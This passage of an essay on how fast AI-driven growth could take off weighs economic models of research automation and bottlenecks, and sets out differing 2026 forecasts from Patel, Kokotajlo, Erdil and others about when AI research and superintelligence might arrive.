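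The model also automates research and ordinary production together. Research in the model uses the economy's general output, which rules out the case the narrow view predicts, where a laboratory fully automates its own work while most other jobs still need people. The model shows how slow an explosion could be if automation spreads through the whole economy in the usual way, but it can't show whether AI research will be automated before other work.

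Its measurements are shaky too. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a method they call a "heroic measurement". For private business, ChatGPT's answers imply that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If tasks had moved to machines at only half the reported rate, that lower bound would fall to 0.1. The faster simulation also starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, twice the long-run American rate, so its dates are a better guide to how long an explosion takes than to when to expect one.

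Bayesian Investor accepts the structure of the model but expects at least 30% growth by 2040. The blogger predicts that by around 2030 robots will do general labour as well as a typical person. Other limits, such as energy, would then replace human labour as the weak link. Jones and Tonetti think people may keep doing some tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring a renovated building.

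Bayesian Investor is right that when tasks can't easily substitute for one another, growth slows only while some essential task improves slowly. The blogger's evidence for robots by 2030 is much weaker. It comes partly from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, which the blogger extends from cognitive to physical work. Charles Jones takes self-driving cars as a sign that automating physical work is slow, since they are still spreading more than twenty years after the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless cars.

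### Three forecasts from November 2026

Forecasts that Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil made in November 2026 show how these assumptions affect expectations. On 13 November, Patel wrote that AI was a couple of years, and possibly only a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He expected AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

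Patel changed his mind mainly because of how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. He argues that AI research mostly rewards combining known ideas. In the two-input model, this means that such research already has much of the *K* it needs. His forecast for every other field requires more than that. In his reply to critics, he says he still believes models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful in ordinary jobs. For his forecast to hold, automated research would have to remove this weakness before 2030.

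Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed their disagreement on Patel's podcast two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, and Erdil now works at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at 10–20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

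Erdil traced the difference to how much each of them believes in a software-only explosion. He describes this as a scenario in which compute and the supply of data not generated by AI stay fixed, so better AI must use them so much more efficiently that progress continues through many factors of ten. He thinks the evidence is too weak to conclude that this is likely within three years. In other words, he doubts how far *S* can grow, and how much it can achieve, while important parts of *K* stay fixed. This is consistent with his and Barnett's argument that a shortage of experiments would stop a software explosion early.

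Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He accepts that progress may accelerate less than he expects after that. But he thinks current weaknesses, such as models' need for enormous amounts of data, will "melt away" as research speeds up. If so, AI will soon learn from experience as flexibly as people do and can acquire the rest of *K* for itself. Erdil treats real-world data as a fixed resource, whereas Kokotajlo expects better algorithms to make the shortage matter much less.

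According to Davidson and Houlden, the 2025 research for AI 2027 gave a median forecast of eight months to get from a superhuman programmer to a superintelligent AI researcher, then five more to reach superintelligence in every cognitive field. They put the chance of a faster software explosion at roughly 20%. The first step depends mainly on AI research. The disagreement matters most for the second step, which also assumes that AI will almost immediately learn everything else it needs to know about medicine, business or government, so Reed could accept the eight-month estimate but reject the five-month one.

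The AI researcher Nathan Lambert draws a different conclusion from similar evidence in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run AI on huge numbers of chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". As programming gets easier, progress is limited by the supply of good ideas.

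METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled fits all these forecasts so far. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Erdil's view allows a doubling as long as a shortage of compute or data limits the gains later. Even Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different, and that either would justify making serious plans now. For 2027, Erdil expected AI that could beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots to fold laundry at about human speed, which would be remarkable progress but still a long way from AI that can do every job.

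### Why a broad dependence need not be slow

Take-off could be fast or slow under either view. A narrow loop can stall if its returns are too low, and a broad one can accelerate if AI speeds up enough of the wider economy. Hanson, one of the strongest critics of a sudden explosion in one laboratory, expected the world economy to double every one to twelve months. That growth would span the whole economy and be far faster than any in history.

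Many outside inputs are slow partly because people do the work. An experiment may take a month to run, but researchers spend more months designing it, getting equipment, interpreting the result and deciding what to try next. If these steps take eleven months and AI cuts them to a week, the cycle shrinks from a year to about five weeks. Results then arrive roughly ten times as often, even though the experiment still takes a month. AI can also run many experiments in parallel, although that doesn't help much when each one depends on the last.

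People can also move to tasks AI can't do, which Benjamin Jones includes in his model of research. If machines become infinitely good at 90% of the tasks and the original workforce concentrates on the other 10%, each remaining task gets ten times as many people. Research then goes ten times as fast if there is no substitution between tasks, and a hundred times as fast if their substitutability is 0.5. This works only if the people can do the remaining tasks and extra staff speed those tasks up. For example, having ten times as many doctors would not shorten a two-year clinical trial to ten weeks.

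A weak link may also disappear. In the two-input model, anything that starts in *K* stays there forever. In reality, a company can build a simulator or a robot that does the job, and the task then improves at the speed of machines. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines take over a growing share of the tasks, while the substitutability between tasks never changes. So even if we measure how much a laboratory needs human judgement today, we won't know how much it will need after several more generations of AI.

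Another economic model, from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), gives a much faster result. In this model, research in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on AI trends, fully automating software research and only 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity, the point where the model's output becomes infinite, within six years. The simulation relies on feedback from the wider economy, so it supports a form of the broad view, but it also suggests that AI wouldn't have to automate most of the economy first.

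The gap between six years and Jones and Tonetti's forty comes largely from what each model automates and how fast. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues automate AI research ahead of ordinary production, while Jones and Tonetti automate research and ordinary production together. Bottlenecks don't prevent the six-year result if automation advances fast enough, but whether it would is the point in dispute. Trammell's limits on how many researchers can work at once would slow take-off. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* says that automating research would probably still produce a technological explosion.

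We can infer little about the speed of take-off from a bottleneck unless we can also estimate how much it would slow growth. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) complain that people who expect land, energy or physical limits to stop growth quickly rarely calculate how much it could accelerate first. Defenders of a fast take-off should make a similar calculation when they say that AI will find a way around every shortage.

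Take-off speed can also differ between AI research, general ability and the economy. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the claims that AI will soon automate its own improvement, that superintelligence will follow quickly, and that the world will change radically soon after that. Each step needs different outside inputs. AI could automate its own improvement within months but take years to learn what it needs to become superintelligent. Radical change in the world could take much longer, because it also requires factories, laws and customers. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' growth forecasts to the economists' emphasis on bottlenecks.

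A slow economic take-off might give people less time than it seems to. In his working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring some of the dangers sooner. Raising output requires improving nearly every link in the chain, but breaking just one can cause a disaster. An AI that is superhuman only at programming might barely raise national income, yet somebody could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.
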